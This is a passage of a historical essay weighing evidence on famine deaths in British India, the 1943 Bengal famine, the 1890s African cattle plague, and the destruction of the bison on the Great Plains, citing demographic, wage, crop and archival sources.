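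Both sides also compare the British period with the one before it. Sourabh and Myllyntaus (2015), in *Famines in Late Nineteenth-Century India*, count 24 major famines between 1850 and 1899, more than in any other recorded half-century. Roy objects that earlier famines are known mainly from travellers' accounts and from court chronicles, whose writers had reason to praise their royal patrons, so the higher count after 1850 may partly reflect better records. Severe famines did happen before British rule, including the Deccan famine of 1630–32, which was among the worst of the Mughal period, and one in 1702–04 that killed more than two million people. Nobody can say reliably whether famines became more frequent under the British, but the chronicles do suggest that some earlier rulers controlled prices and banned grain exports, which Lytton refused to do.

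### Fifty million or 165 million

The largest death tolls in this dispute come from Sullivan and Hickel's *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023). They compared death rates that the demographer Tim Dyson had reconstructed from the censuses with two baseline rates. One is India's rate in the 1880s, 37.2 deaths per thousand people a year. The other is the average for England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 27.18 per thousand. They chose England because the economist Robert Allen had suggested that living standards in India and western Europe were similar in the sixteenth century.

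| Decade | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Excess over India in the 1880s | Excess over early modern England |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | none | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | 50 million | 165 million |

In the 1890s India had about 280 million people, and its death rate was 7.4 per thousand higher than in the 1880s, which comes to about 21 million excess deaths over the decade. Measured against England, the difference is 17.4 per thousand, or about 49 million deaths. Al Jazeera's headline figure of 100 million covers 1880 to 1920 and lies roughly between the totals that the two baselines give for that longer period.

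Most of these deaths are unrelated to the three famines. The 1876–78 famine predates the period, and the other two fall mainly in the 1890s. Measured against the English baseline, there were 27 million excess deaths in the 1880s and 37 million in the 1900s, decades without a famine on the scale of those three. Sullivan and Hickel put deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic at about 20 million, almost all of the excess over the Indian baseline for 1911–20.

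Neither baseline is neutral. The 1880s followed a severe famine, and India's death rate was already very high, so using that decade as normal treats a poor and unhealthy population as the standard. The English rate may be too low, because England had a cool climate, no cholera and much less malaria, and there is no evidence that Indians had ever died at that rate. Roy also doubts the wage figures behind Allen's comparison, which come mostly from northern India and include little detail about who earned them or for what work.

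A third possible baseline is India's own death rate in the 1920s, which Roy puts at 33 to 38 per thousand. If that had been the normal rate from 1881 to 1920, there would have been about 41 million excess deaths at 38 per thousand, or 98 million at 33. This baseline at least describes the same country under the same rulers, but it includes any gains by then from railways, cleaner water and the control of epidemics.

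In the 1900s, the death rate was 47.6 per thousand in northern India and 34.5 in the south, although the Deccan famines had struck mainly the south. This counts against Roy's claim that the north was spared, but it also means famine cannot account for most of the excess. The death records cannot show whether British rule raised the everyday death rate, because they begin only in the 1860s, a century after the British took control of Bengal.

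## Prices, wages and cabinet papers: the Bengal famine of 1943

By 1943 India had gone more than forty years without a great famine. Two to three million people then died in Bengal. The soil moisture study that tied the earlier famines to drought found no drought behind this one, so historians have had to look for causes in market prices, wage books, crop estimates and the wartime correspondence between Calcutta, Delhi and London.

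### From the fall of Burma to the famine

Japan captured Rangoon, the capital of British Burma, in March 1942 and cut off Burmese rice. Bengal had imported little of it, but Ceylon and western India depended on it, and buyers for those places turned to Bengal. Bengal imported 296,000 tons more rice than it exported in the first seven months of 1941, but exported 185,000 tons more than it imported in the same months of 1942, according to the Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945), the official investigation.

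The army feared a Japanese landing, so in spring 1942 the government began a policy of "denial" along the coast to keep food and transport out of enemy hands. Its agents bought and removed up to 40,000 tons of rice from three coastal districts. Officials also removed boats that could carry ten or more passengers from the delta, where people travelled and traded mainly by river. By November, only 20,417 of the 66,563 registered boats remained. Officials held 17,546 at reception stations without maintaining them, and the owners of another 19,471 had left to find work elsewhere. The Commission thought the rice purchases were too small to cause scarcity, though they frightened farmers into holding on to grain. It judged the loss of the boats more harmful, because it slowed the movement of rice and ruined many fishermen.

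In July 1942 Bihar, Orissa and Bengal each banned rice exports without a permit. On 16 October a cyclone and three tidal waves struck western Bengal, and a fungus then attacked the winter crop, which normally supplied nearly three-quarters of the province's rice. Military censors concealed the scale of the cyclone damage until January. The government was paying for military construction partly by printing money. The price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August.

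The government protected Calcutta, where factories made more than half of India's war goods. By the end of 1942 employers, with official backing, were supplying subsidised food to more than a million workers and their families. People in the villages had no such scheme. The government also bought rice in the countryside to feed the city. When it dropped price controls in March 1943, rural prices soared.

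District officers reported hunger from February and deaths in the streets by June. The government did not make relief for the destitute in Calcutta official policy until August. It never declared a famine. A declaration would have obliged it to follow the Famine Codes, and the governor of Bengal told the viceroy, "we simply have not the food." In November a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, called in the army to distribute supplies, and in December farmers brought in an excellent harvest.

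Deaths peaked that month, as malaria, cholera and smallpox spread among people weakened by hunger. The Commission estimated 1.5 million deaths, but the member mainly responsible for that figure later called it too low. Amartya Sen used the Commission's method and arrived at about three million.

### What a day's wage could buy

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and famines*, asked how much food each group of people could obtain with what it had to sell. For a labourer selling days of work, this was the daily wage divided by the price of rice. Sen found both in the log books of a farm and a dairy near Bolpur, in western Bengal, and in local price records. In December 1941 an unskilled man earned 0.37 rupees a day and a seer of rice (about two pounds) cost 0.14 rupees, so a day's work bought about 5.3 pounds. In May 1943 he earned 0.50 rupees, but a seer cost 0.78 rupees, so a day's work bought only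 1.3 pounds.

| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Rice a day's wage bought (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 5.3 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| February 1943 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 4.2 |

By May 1943 wages had risen by 35 percent, while the price of rice had risen more than fivefold. A day's wage then bought a pound and a third of rice, which barely feeds one working adult and leaves nothing for a family or for days without work. These figures come from one locality and don't record how many days' work men could find. But an index for the whole province shows a similar fall, of about two-thirds, in what farm wages could buy in 1942–43.

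Other people who sold goods or services to buy rice fared as badly. By summer 1943 the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941. Farmers who grew their own rice were much safer. In a survey of 386 villages, 9.6 percent of fishing families and 4.6 percent of farm labouring families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3 percent of peasant farmers and sharecroppers.

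Prices and wages can show who lost the power to buy food and when, but not why rice became so expensive, since either a shortage or a surge in spending can raise the price.

### How much rice there was

Sen estimated each year's supply as the sum of the winter crop harvested the previous December, the year's two smaller crops and net imports. The supply for 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 percent above that for 1941, a year without famine. With wheat included and population growth allowed for, food per head was still 9 percent higher than in 1941. Late shipments cannot explain the difference, because it is still 7 percent without the extra grain that arrived in the last months of 1943.

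Sen therefore blamed the famine on a wartime boom. Soldiers, building workers and Calcutta's protected employees could pay more for food, and traders and farmers held rice back because prices were doubling within a year while a loan cost about 7 percent. He does not deny that rice was short relative to demand, and in a 2011 exchange with Tauger in the New York Review of Books he objected to being read as denying it.

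The Commission also found that current supply was higher in 1943, at 43 weeks of the province's needs, than in 1941, at 39 weeks. It still concluded that 1943 was three weeks short, because it assumed that only six weeks' worth of old rice was left over from earlier years. It said that 1941 had more than enough rice in total, which implies over 13 weeks' worth of old rice that year. Nobody had measured either stock, and Sen dismissed the six weeks as a guess.

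The historian Mark Tauger challenges the crop figures. He cites the plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan, who found that yields of winter rice at two research stations often fell to a tenth of the previous year's, and that the weather favoured the fungus all over Bengal. Sen replied that two stations could not represent 27 districts, and that he had used the Commission's corrected figures, not the raw forecasts. Tauger answered that the corrections had changed the estimates of planted land but kept the forecast yields per acre. He seems to be right about this, since the passage Sen quotes from the Commission's report describes yields as officials' estimates, made as a share of a "normal" crop.

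Official forecasts did account for the damage, and show the winter crop falling by more than half in six districts of western and northern Bengal. It is unclear how far they still overestimated the harvest. The Commission put the winter crop at 29 weeks' supply, so if the true harvest was about 14 percent smaller than that, 1943 had no more new rice than 1941. An error of that size is easy to believe, but 1941 had no famine. For shortage alone to explain the famine, the error would have to have been much larger or the stocks of old rice unusually low.

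The economist Peter Bowbrick is harsher, and in *Toxic Famine Research* (2020) he accuses Sen of relying on false evidence and false statistics. His stronger objection is practical. He argues that a government that plans for a shortage that never comes wastes some money, while one that trusts an optimistic crop estimate may let people starve.

Ó Gráda (2010) argues in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that if Bengal had more food per head than in 1941 while millions starved, then either other people ate much more or large amounts of rice were hidden. To find hidden rice, the government sent some 30,000 temporary workers in June 1943 to help village committees count stocks, and in August 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The district searches found about 300,000 tons, roughly 12 days' supply for the province, and officials considered almost none of it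 surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also stayed fairly high in early 1944, when traders with hidden stocks should have been selling them.

This is good evidence against large hoards, though searchers could easily have missed a few extra sacks in each of several million farmhouses. A real shortage is therefore the likelier explanation, but Ó Gráda's comparison of 24 districts also supports part of Sen's argument. The harvest fell most in the west, while nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east, and the size of a district's crop loss did not predict the rise in its death rate. Eastern districts normally had to buy rice from elsewhere. By October a maund of rice cost 80 rupees in parts of the east, about twice the black market price in Calcutta.

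Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal could have managed the shortfall in peacetime, but that it became deadly because the authorities would not divert food from the war. The crop figures are too poor to settle how large the shortfall was. The argument over shipping does not depend on its size, though, because, as Sen points out, relief required a large public stock of food whatever had caused the famine.

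### What London knew and what it sent

Letters and telegrams between the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, and the secretary of state for India, Leo Amery, show what London heard and when. In December 1942 Delhi reported a poor rice crop and asked for ships to bring in 600,000 tons of wheat, mainly for a shortage outside Bengal. Amery wrote in a memorandum that the shortfall in rice and millet was small compared with a national cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons. On 16 January 1943 London refused most of the request. Ten days later Linlithgow wrote that he had told Bengal's chief minister to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short." In March he called the position in Bengal disquieting but said that India's as a whole had much improved.

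The governor of Bengal raised the alarm in early July, and by mid-month Linlithgow was urgently demanding imports. Amery took the case to the War Cabinet on 31 July. Ministers blamed hoarding and held that imports would not solve the problem. They offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait at Colombo for instructions.

The Commission thought the famine seriously affected about six million people. At a pound a day each, 150,000 tons would have fed them for eight weeks, if all of it had reached them.

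On 7 September Linlithgow reported to Amery that the searches had found hardly any hoarded rice. General Auchinleck, the commander of the forces in India, told London that food imports mattered at least as much as munitions. On 24 September the War Cabinet still refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Amery wrote in his diary that Winston Churchill might be right, from the point of view of the war, that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks." But he thought Churchill made too little allowance for Britain's sense of responsibility for its empire. When Amery asked again on 10 November, Churchill began his reply with a remark about Indians "breeding like rabbits."

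Madhusree Mukerjee argues in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) that Churchill's racism kept Britain from sending enough relief in time. Tirthankar Roy, in *The Bengal Famine of 1943* (History Today), calls this naive as political history and finds little evidence that Churchill's opinions shaped cabinet policy. He writes that enemy forces were sinking about a ship a day and that rice-exporting regions lay in the most dangerous waters. Ministers also believed assurances from Calcutta and Delhi that Bengal had enough food.

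Roy's last point is a good defence of the January refusal, but a weaker one of the July decision, which came two weeks after the viceroy had changed his mind, and it does not apply to September. The danger at sea is also a better reason for not fetching rice than for limiting wheat from Australia. The shortage of ships was real, but the transport minister measured it against a military plan that the cabinet had already approved, so it reflected the cabinet's priorities as well as losses at sea.

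Amery's diary is strong evidence of what Churchill said because Amery recorded it at the time, though he was on the losing side of the argument. It can't show whether another prime minister would have released the ships. Historians could come closer to an answer by working out which cargoes the grain would have displaced on each voyage.

The failures inside India were as large as London's. The food minister of Bengal, H. S. Suhrawardy, insisted for months that the province had enough rice, and later explained that talk of shortage would have spread panic. Neighbouring provinces kept their trade barriers, although winter rice that sold for 14 rupees a maund in Bengal cost 8 in Bihar and about 6 in Orissa. Delhi's plan called for other provinces to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in the year from December 1942. In the first seven months they sent 44,000 tons, about 170,000 tons less than an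 even schedule required. That shortfall was larger than the shipments the War Cabinet offered in July, and the grain would not have needed to cross an ocean.

The viceroy's government shares the blame with provincial ministers, because it could override their trade barriers. In May 1943 it ordered free trade in eastern India, but it gave up in July, when prices in the neighbouring provinces reached their legal maximum. Larger supplies reached Bengal only in the last three months of the year, after the worst of the starvation had passed. In those months 276,000 tons of rice and wheat arrived, compared with an average of about 109,000 tons in earlier quarters.

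## Veterinary and travellers' reports: the African cattle plague of the 1890s

Historians have much less evidence about the famines that followed rinderpest in Africa than about the Bengal famine, for which they have market prices, crop estimates and cabinet papers. In most of the places where cattle died, no government had yet counted people or herds, so the evidence consists of missionaries' letters, travellers' books, a few veterinary reports and what survivors told their children. These sources are good enough to trace the disease from the Red Sea to Cape Town, but they are poor evidence of how many people died.

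Rinderpest, a close relative of measles, struck African cattle that had no immunity to it. Whole herds fell ill at once with fever and inflammation of the mouth and gut. Survivors were immune, and cows passed some protection to their calves. The disease came back every few years, but the Rift Valley Institute's *Unequal Adaptations* (2021) describes the later outbreaks as less catastrophic.

### From the Red Sea to Cape Town

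According to the usual account, around 1887 the Italians brought cattle, some of them infected, from India or southern Russia to Massawa, the Red Sea port they had occupied in 1885. Crummey (2002), in *Explaining Famines in Ethiopian History*, describes how the disease got inland. In March 1888 the Ethiopian emperor, Yohannes IV, besieged an Italian garrison near the port. In April, with a Sudanese army in his central provinces and two vassals allied against him, he gave up the siege and marched south with captured Italian cattle. By August he had reached Gojjam, in the north-western highlands, and the disease had followed him. Herders and traders then spread it by moving cattle to fresh pasture, crowding them around wells and selling them on.

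Frederick Lugard, a British officer who travelled through East Africa for a chartered company between 1889 and 1892, thought the plague had begun on the coast opposite Aden at the end of 1889. In his 1893 book he expected it to reach Ethiopia next, although Ethiopia had lost most of its cattle five years earlier. His dates for places he visited himself are more reliable. The disease had not reached Maasai country in spring 1890, but when he returned that autumn the cattle and buffalo there were dead. In September 1891 he reached Kavalli, near Lake Albert, a few weeks after every ox had died. By July 1892 the disease was at the north end of Lake Nyasa (Lake Malawi).

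The Zambezi held up rinderpest until early 1896. South of the river, people moved goods by ox-wagon, which spread the disease. The historian van Onselen, in *Reactions to Rinderpest in Southern Africa 1896-97*, quotes the Cape Colony's chief vet, who calculated that the disease covered 20 miles a day for 25 days. On 31 March it was 16 miles from the colony's border. By November 1897 it was killing game on Cecil Rhodes's estate in Cape Town.

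### Who counted the cattle

Most figures for cattle deaths are impressions, and few come from counts.

| Region | Share of cattle lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian highlands | Up to 90 or 95% | Reports by residents and travellers |
| North end of Lake Nyasa | Over 90% | Alfred Sharpe, a British official passing through in 1892 |
| Bechuanaland (now Botswana) | At least 90% | Colonial annual report |
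| Transkei | About 90% | A rough estimate |
| Basutoland (now Lesotho) | About half | A later historian's study |
| Cape Colony without Transkei and Pondoland | 35% | Estimated fall from 1.64 to 1.06 million head |

The Basutoland figure comes from the historian Pule Phoofolo's thesis *In time of plague* and is far below the 95 percent that writers often give for African herds across southern Africa. Local figures can also confirm the worst reports. In one Cape district, an inspector reported that Africans' herds had fallen from about 4,500 to 467, a loss of 90 percent. The colony-wide figure is lower partly because it includes white farmers' cattle, and partly because calves born and animals bought in the meantime offset some of the deaths.

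Nor did everyone who saw the cattle die know what was killing them. A doctor in Zanzibar called the disease a kind of anthrax, while Sharpe and several others thought it was a lung disease. Some of the deaths may indeed have had another cause, since a cattle disease had already swept through Maasai herds in the 1880s. The wild animals are the best evidence for rinderpest. Buffalo, eland and warthog died in huge numbers, and near Lake Mweru in October 1892 Sharpe counted more than forty dead antelope within half a mile of his camp. (Van Onselen credits the description of these deaths to Lugard, who was quoting Sharpe.)

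### From dead cattle to dead people

People died because they lost everything that cattle did for them, which varied with how they lived. They rarely caught anything from the cattle and could eat the meat safely.

Herders such as the Maasai and the Hima of the lakes region lived largely on milk. Lugard found them gaunt and covered in skin diseases, with no crops and no experience of growing any. He wrote that nearby farming peoples had mostly kept their food because they lived on grain and bananas. People across much of the region farmed with hoes and could still plant after their cattle died, but Ethiopian farmers could not, because they ploughed with oxen.

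People also relied on cattle for transport and savings. In parts of southern Africa the cost of moving goods rose tenfold, and in northern Bechuanaland a 200-pound bag of meal cost £10. Khama, the chief of the Bangwato there, reportedly owned three or four hundred trained oxen and afterwards could not make up a single wagon team. One African name for the disease in the Cape was *masilangane*, "let us all be equal." People who would normally have sold a cow to buy grain in a bad year had none to sell when grain was most expensive. In Sen's terms, they lost their entitlement to food when they lost their cattle.

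### Ethiopia, 1888–92

Ethiopians call these years the *Kefu Qen*, the evil days. The standard account is Pankhurst's *The Great Ethiopian Famine of 1888-1892* (1966). Its most vivid material comes from Aleqa Lemma, an Ethiopian who lived through the famine and was certain that the death of the oxen had caused it. Crummey re-examined the evidence, including documents published since then, and judged that Pankhurst's account stands up well.

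Dated letters show how the famine spread. In autumn 1888 a missionary's correspondent on the Eritrean plateau reported pillaging, sick herds and a harvest that had failed for lack of rain. By February 1889 an Italian diplomat described misery in four northern provinces. In Shewa, further south, the cattle were dead by May 1889, but Lemma remembered no famine at that point. Hunger came after the rains that summer, and starving crowds gathered at the capital of the new emperor, Menelik II. Between May and October 1890 a small Protestant community near Gondar lost 177 members. People were still starving in 1892.

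Drought probably mattered at the start and in the north. The Nile's flow, which reflects rain over much of the highlands, was lower in 1888 than in any other year between 1871 and 1898. Yet Lemma insisted that the rains had been regular. Lemma's account and the reports of drought can both be right, because the reports come from Eritrea, which lies outside the Blue Nile basin and can have quite different weather from Shewa.

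The loss of oxen alone does not easily explain how long the famine lasted. Crummey cites a calculation that a herd reduced by 90 percent and growing about 14 percent a year would need up to twelve years to regain half its size and seventeen to recover fully. At 5 percent growth, full recovery would take 47 years. Yet the famine was over after 1892, when there can have been only a fraction of the old number of oxen. Farmers had begun to plough with horses, mules and donkeys, which do not catch rinderpest. Locusts and armyworms had also destroyed crops in several of the worst years, so a few seasons without them would have helped.

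Disease killed many of the hungry, but there was probably no single great smallpox epidemic. Crummey found only two first-hand reports of smallpox, both from the Massawa region and Eritrea. The "cholera" and "typhus" in other letters may have been the ordinary diarrhoea and fevers of starving people. One British consular agent suspected this and suggested "starvation fever" as the real name.

### Did a third of Ethiopians die?

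Nobody knows what share of Ethiopia's population died in the famine, though reference works often repeat that it was a third. Ethiopia held its first national census in 1984, and its borders were moving at the time of the famine because Menelik was conquering large territories to the south. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) gives 1.5 million deaths, which is a third of the population if it was 4.5 million, but 15 percent if it was 10 million. The table gives the same figure for Sudan in the same years, where war and forced displacement did much of the damage. Identical round numbers for two countries without censuses suggest that both estimates are rough.

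*Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025) warns that methods differ from famine to famine and that there is very little nineteenth-century data for Africa south of the Sahara. Where deaths clearly passed 100,000 but no authoritative estimate exists, the list gives "100,000+" as a placeholder, as it does for East Africa in 1896–1900. Our World in Data, a statistics website, quotes the foundation's view that better demographic work usually produces lower estimates than those of journalists and other witnesses.

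Two things probably inflate the death estimates in the Ethiopian reports. The writers lived in ports, mission stations and capitals, where the starving gathered, and many people left their villages without dying. An Italian traveller met refugees from Shewa near Harar in 1891, and a missionary wrote of whole families going into exile. But nobody recorded deaths in remote districts, which would lower the estimates. Pankhurst's evidence is strong for when and where people starved, and Crummey endorses that part but gives no death toll. Half a million, one million or two million deaths are all quite possible.

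### The Maasai and southern Africa

Writers often say that two-thirds of the Maasai in what is now Tanzania died. Like the claim that a third of Ethiopians died, this estimate is weak because there was no earlier count. Many survivors also took refuge with farming neighbours, which makes the deaths harder to estimate. Rinderpest was one of several disasters. The Maasai had already lost cattle to the earlier disease and raided their neighbours to replace them, and then smallpox struck. In central Kenya in 1898–99, people faced drought, locusts, smallpox, cattle disease and passing caravans' demand for food. The few European witnesses guessed that between 50 and 90 percent of people in the affected areas had died.

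In southern Africa the same loss of cattle had very different results. In Bechuanaland people starved, some villages were almost empty while women as well as men looked for work, and a court convicted two women of stealing and eating a young donkey. In *Rinderpest and Famine in the Eastern Bechuanaland Protectorate*, Molosiwa (2014) traces famines in the Bangwato reserve to the loss of cattle and finds that the effects lasted to the end of the century. The Herero of South West Africa, left without milk, were hit hard when malaria followed. In *The Great Rinderpest Epidemic in Natal and Zululand*, Ballard blames a combination of locusts, drought, rinderpest and a second cattle disease, East Coast fever.

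Phoofolo's *Face to Face with Famine* (2003) finds that Basutoland had a critical food shortage but no major famine, and that it recovered quickly. Half the cattle had survived, and people ploughed with their ponies. The study is a useful check on van Onselen because it follows one society through the whole crisis, while van Onselen draws on colonial reports from many territories and so collects the most dramatic incidents from each. But Basutoland was farming country, so its recovery is weak evidence of how herders who lived on milk fared.

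### Bush and flies

Some of the deaths may have come years later, through tsetse flies. The flies live in shady bush, feed on blood, and carry the parasites that cause sleeping sickness in people and a similar disease in cattle. Grazing, burning and cultivation keep bush down. When herds and herders disappeared, thickets grew over the pasture, and the flies fed on wild animals, which recovered faster than cattle. New cattle brought into the area then caught the disease, which made it harder for people to return.

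The political scientist Helge Kjekshus made this the centre of *Ecology Control and Economic Development in East African History* (1977). He argued that East Africans had kept the tsetse fly under control for generations, until rinderpest, followed by colonial wars and policies, destroyed that control. The mechanism is sound, but his evidence for conditions before the 1890s is weaker. It depends heavily on travellers who described well-populated country along the routes they happened to take. Nobody had mapped the flies before the 1890s, so some of their apparent advance may reflect Europeans starting to look for them.

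Rinderpest killed the buffalo and warthog that tsetse flies fed on, and the flies vanished from parts of southern Africa for years. They expanded their range later, and only in some regions.

The link between the cattle plague and sleeping sickness is weakest for the best-known epidemic, around Lake Victoria. The tsetse flies there lived in vegetation along the shore and did not depend on overgrown pasture, though they may have bitten people more often once the cattle were gone. *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940* also points to increased trade and migration under colonial rule, which could have carried the parasite to new places. Older writers blamed Henry Morton Stanley's 1887 expedition up the Congo, but that theory is much disputed.

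### Fences, shooting and inoculation

By the 1890s, European vets had known for more than 150 years how to stop rinderpest. In 1715 the papal physician Giovanni Lancisi contained an outbreak in central Italy by separating sick and healthy cattle, killing infected animals and burying the carcasses deep, according to *Decision Support for Mitigation of Livestock Disease*. Lugard thought that ordinary veterinary precautions would probably have stopped the African epidemic too. That was optimistic, because most of the continent had no veterinary service and infected wild herds crossed borders. The criticism is fairer when applied to the Cape Colony, which received a warning in 1892 and did almost nothing until the disease was already spreading quickly south.

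The Cape government then put up fences, posted guards and shot every herd in which the disease appeared. At first it paid no compensation, which gave owners a reason to hide sick animals, and van Onselen thinks this may have helped the disease spread. Farmers also worked out that if between 2 and 10 of every 100 infected cattle recovered, shooting all 100 left the owner worse off. The policy made sense only if it saved other people's herds, and the disease kept spreading anyway. A Tswana chief, Molala, asked the Cape's chief vet, "can you do nothing but kill?" The government stopped the shooting in response to public opposition, and the whole campaign cost it over a million pounds.

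Officials applied the rules more harshly to Africans. In the Transvaal, guards dipped African travellers, but not white ones, bodily in disinfectant. The veterinary notice *South Africa*, of January 1897, complained that Africans were not intelligent enough to value the controls. Van Onselen found that white farmers, who travelled and traded more, very often spread the disease.

The German bacteriologist Robert Koch landed in Cape Town on 1 December 1896 and was experimenting at Kimberley four days later, with help from the diamond company De Beers. His method, announced in early 1897, used bile from infected cattle to make healthy ones immune. The results were erratic and supplies were short, so the Cape did not make inoculation compulsory. *Rinderpest in the Philippines* (1901), an American veterinary notice, reported that inoculation had reduced losses somewhat in Africa.

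### Who gained

Unlike the slaughter of bison on the Great Plains, the death of Africa's cattle was unintended, but some colonists quickly saw its advantages. Lugard called the plague a terrible visitation and wanted a commission to study it. He also wrote of the herding peoples that "their pride has been humbled and our progress facilitated," and thought the Maasai would otherwise have fought the British. In 1904 Maasai leaders agreed to leave their pastures in the central Rift Valley, which the government wanted for white settlers, and move to two reserves.

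Further south, the campaign against rinderpest helped to provoke resistance. Basotho knew that whites had fenced off Pondoland before annexing it, so when a rinderpest fence went up on their own border in December 1896, a chief's son called Makhaola led armed men to stop the work. In the part of Bechuanaland that the Cape had annexed, police shot cattle belonging to Tswana people, and the conflict grew into the Langeberg rebellion. The Cape crushed it in 1897, confiscated land and sent captives to work for white farmers. Cattle deaths were also part of the background to the 1896–97 risings in Southern Rhodesia. *The Rinderpest Epidemic of 1896-1898* reports a lack of good records on the outbreak there, so it is unclear how large a part they played.

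Employers gained as well. Families needed cash to buy new cattle, so men took paid work. What officials called "rinderpest labour" built part of the railway through Bechuanaland to Rhodesia. One official praised the plague's "very beneficial results," by which he meant that poverty had taught Africans to obey and to work. Some people in the Transkei believed that the government had introduced the disease to drive them into the mines. Van Onselen rejects this, and De Beers and the Cape government spent money fighting the disease, though both later benefited from its effects.

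The gains had limits. Many Africans avoided the Transvaal gold mines, which remained short of workers. Conditions there were so bad that the Cape set up a shelter for sick and destitute men coming home. Van Onselen concludes that rinderpest exaggerated changes already under way in southern Africa and produced no major new ones. Phoofolo similarly thinks that in Basutoland the disease probably sped up existing trends rather than starting new ones.

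## Bison and grazing land: statistical studies of lost food supplies on settler frontiers

Rinderpest starved African herders by killing their cattle. On settler frontiers, colonists destroyed other peoples' food supplies, often without fighting them. Hunters shot game for its hides. Sheep and cattle ate the plants that people gathered and fouled their waterholes. Silt from mines buried the gravel where salmon laid their eggs, and fences later closed off hunting grounds. People who lost one food could turn to another, but settlers usually damaged several at once, and often shot people who killed livestock for food.

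Deaths from lost food supplies are hard to separate from deaths by disease and violence, as California shows. From 1853 gold miners there used jets of water to wash hillsides into the rivers of the Sierra Nevada, damaging salmon rivers. They continued on a large scale until 1884, when a federal court banned the dumping of debris after landowners downstream complained. Sherburne Cook estimated that California's Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in 1848 to about 30,000 in 1870. Most of the fall came in the 1850s, before this kind of mining peaked, so the damage to salmon rivers can explain only part of it. Disease, forced labour and killing also caused deaths in the same valleys.

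The effects of lost food are clearer on the Great Plains, where economists could compare peoples who depended on bison with those who did not.

### From millions of bison to a few hundred

Nobody counted the bison before the slaughter. The zoologist William Hornaday mapped their shrinking range in *The Extermination of the American Bison* (1889), but he compared counting the herds before 1870 to counting the leaves in a forest. Estimates for the time before European settlement run from 10 to 30 million. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) uses a figure of about 8 million for the population before hunters reduced it to fewer than 500. *Bison in Decline* gives about 835 wild survivors in the late 1880s. With either count of survivors, the loss was more than 99.9 percent.

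The bison herds had been shrinking for a long time. *The Destruction of the Bison* (Isenberg, 2000) describes how hunters worked on foot and moved the herds with fire or noise before Europeans brought horses. Horses made hunting so much easier that some farming peoples gave up much of their farming to hunt, and this left them more exposed when the bison disappeared. Drought, settlers' hunting and competition from cattle reduced the eastern herds further. On the upper Missouri, bison did best in the zones between rival nations, where nobody could safely live all year.

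Bison numbers collapsed after 1871, when tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn the hides into commercial leather. Railways had just reached the herds. According to a timeline from the University of Virginia, up to 5,000 hunters killed 4.37 million bison for their hides between 1872 and 1874. That was 36 to 44 percent of the timeline's estimate of 10 to 12 million bison on the Plains in about 1861. Exporters shipped a million hides to England and France in 1875. The southern herd was gone by 1875 according to the timeline and by 1879 according to Hornaday. The last wild northern herds disappeared by 1883.

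Bison had given the Plains nations food, clothing, tents and tools. By the early 1880s there was little other game, and government food supplies were inadequate or did not arrive. People ate their horses and mules, spoiled food and old clothing. Some collected the bones left on the plains and sold them for fertiliser.

### Comparing nations with and without bison

Feir and her colleagues measure how the loss of the bison affected the people who lived through it. They count a nation as exposed if its ancestral territory overlapped the 1870 range on Hornaday's map and if, according to an anthropological handbook, bison was one of its main foods. The second test matters because some nations, such as the Mandan, lived in the middle of bison country but relied mostly on farming. They compare the exposed nations with nations that never relied on bison.

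No income data exist for the years before 1900, so the study uses height, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. The anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured about 15,000 Native Americans between 1888 and 1903, and the study uses nearly 9,000 of these records. In both groups of nations, it compares people born before and after 1886. That year is three years after the last wild herds disappeared, and was chosen because pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat, fat and berries, can last that long. Suppose average height fell from 170 to 168 centimetres in the exposed nations and rose from 167.3 to 168 in the others. The estimated effect would be a loss of 2.7 centimetres, the 2 that the exposed nations lost plus the 0.7 they failed to gain.

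| Outcome | People compared | Exposed nations, relative to nations that never relied on bison |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Born after 1886, against those born earlier | Fell by 2 to 3 cm more |
| Children still alive in 1900 | Mothers who reached the age of 14 after the slaughter began | 10 percentage points fewer |
| Children still alive in 1900 | Mothers born after the slaughter began | 15.5 points fewer |
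| Chance of being female | Born after the slaughter began; born after the bison were gone | About 6 points higher; 9 points higher |
| Men reporting an occupation in 1900 | Aged 20 to 65 | About 19 points fewer |
| Income per person on reservations | 1945 to 2019 | About 25 percent lower |

Before the slaughter, people in the exposed nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than the others, and among the tallest in the world. People born afterwards lost nearly all of that advantage. The surplus of girls also suggests hunger, because male fetuses and newborns are more likely to die when mothers are badly fed.

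The child mortality figures come closest to a count of deaths. Among the younger group of mothers in nations that had relied on bison, about fifteen more of every hundred children had died than in nations that never did. Mothers did not have more children to make up for the losses.

The income gap is about $3,100 a year (in 2010 dollars), on reservations where income averaged $11,781, and it has not narrowed since 1945.

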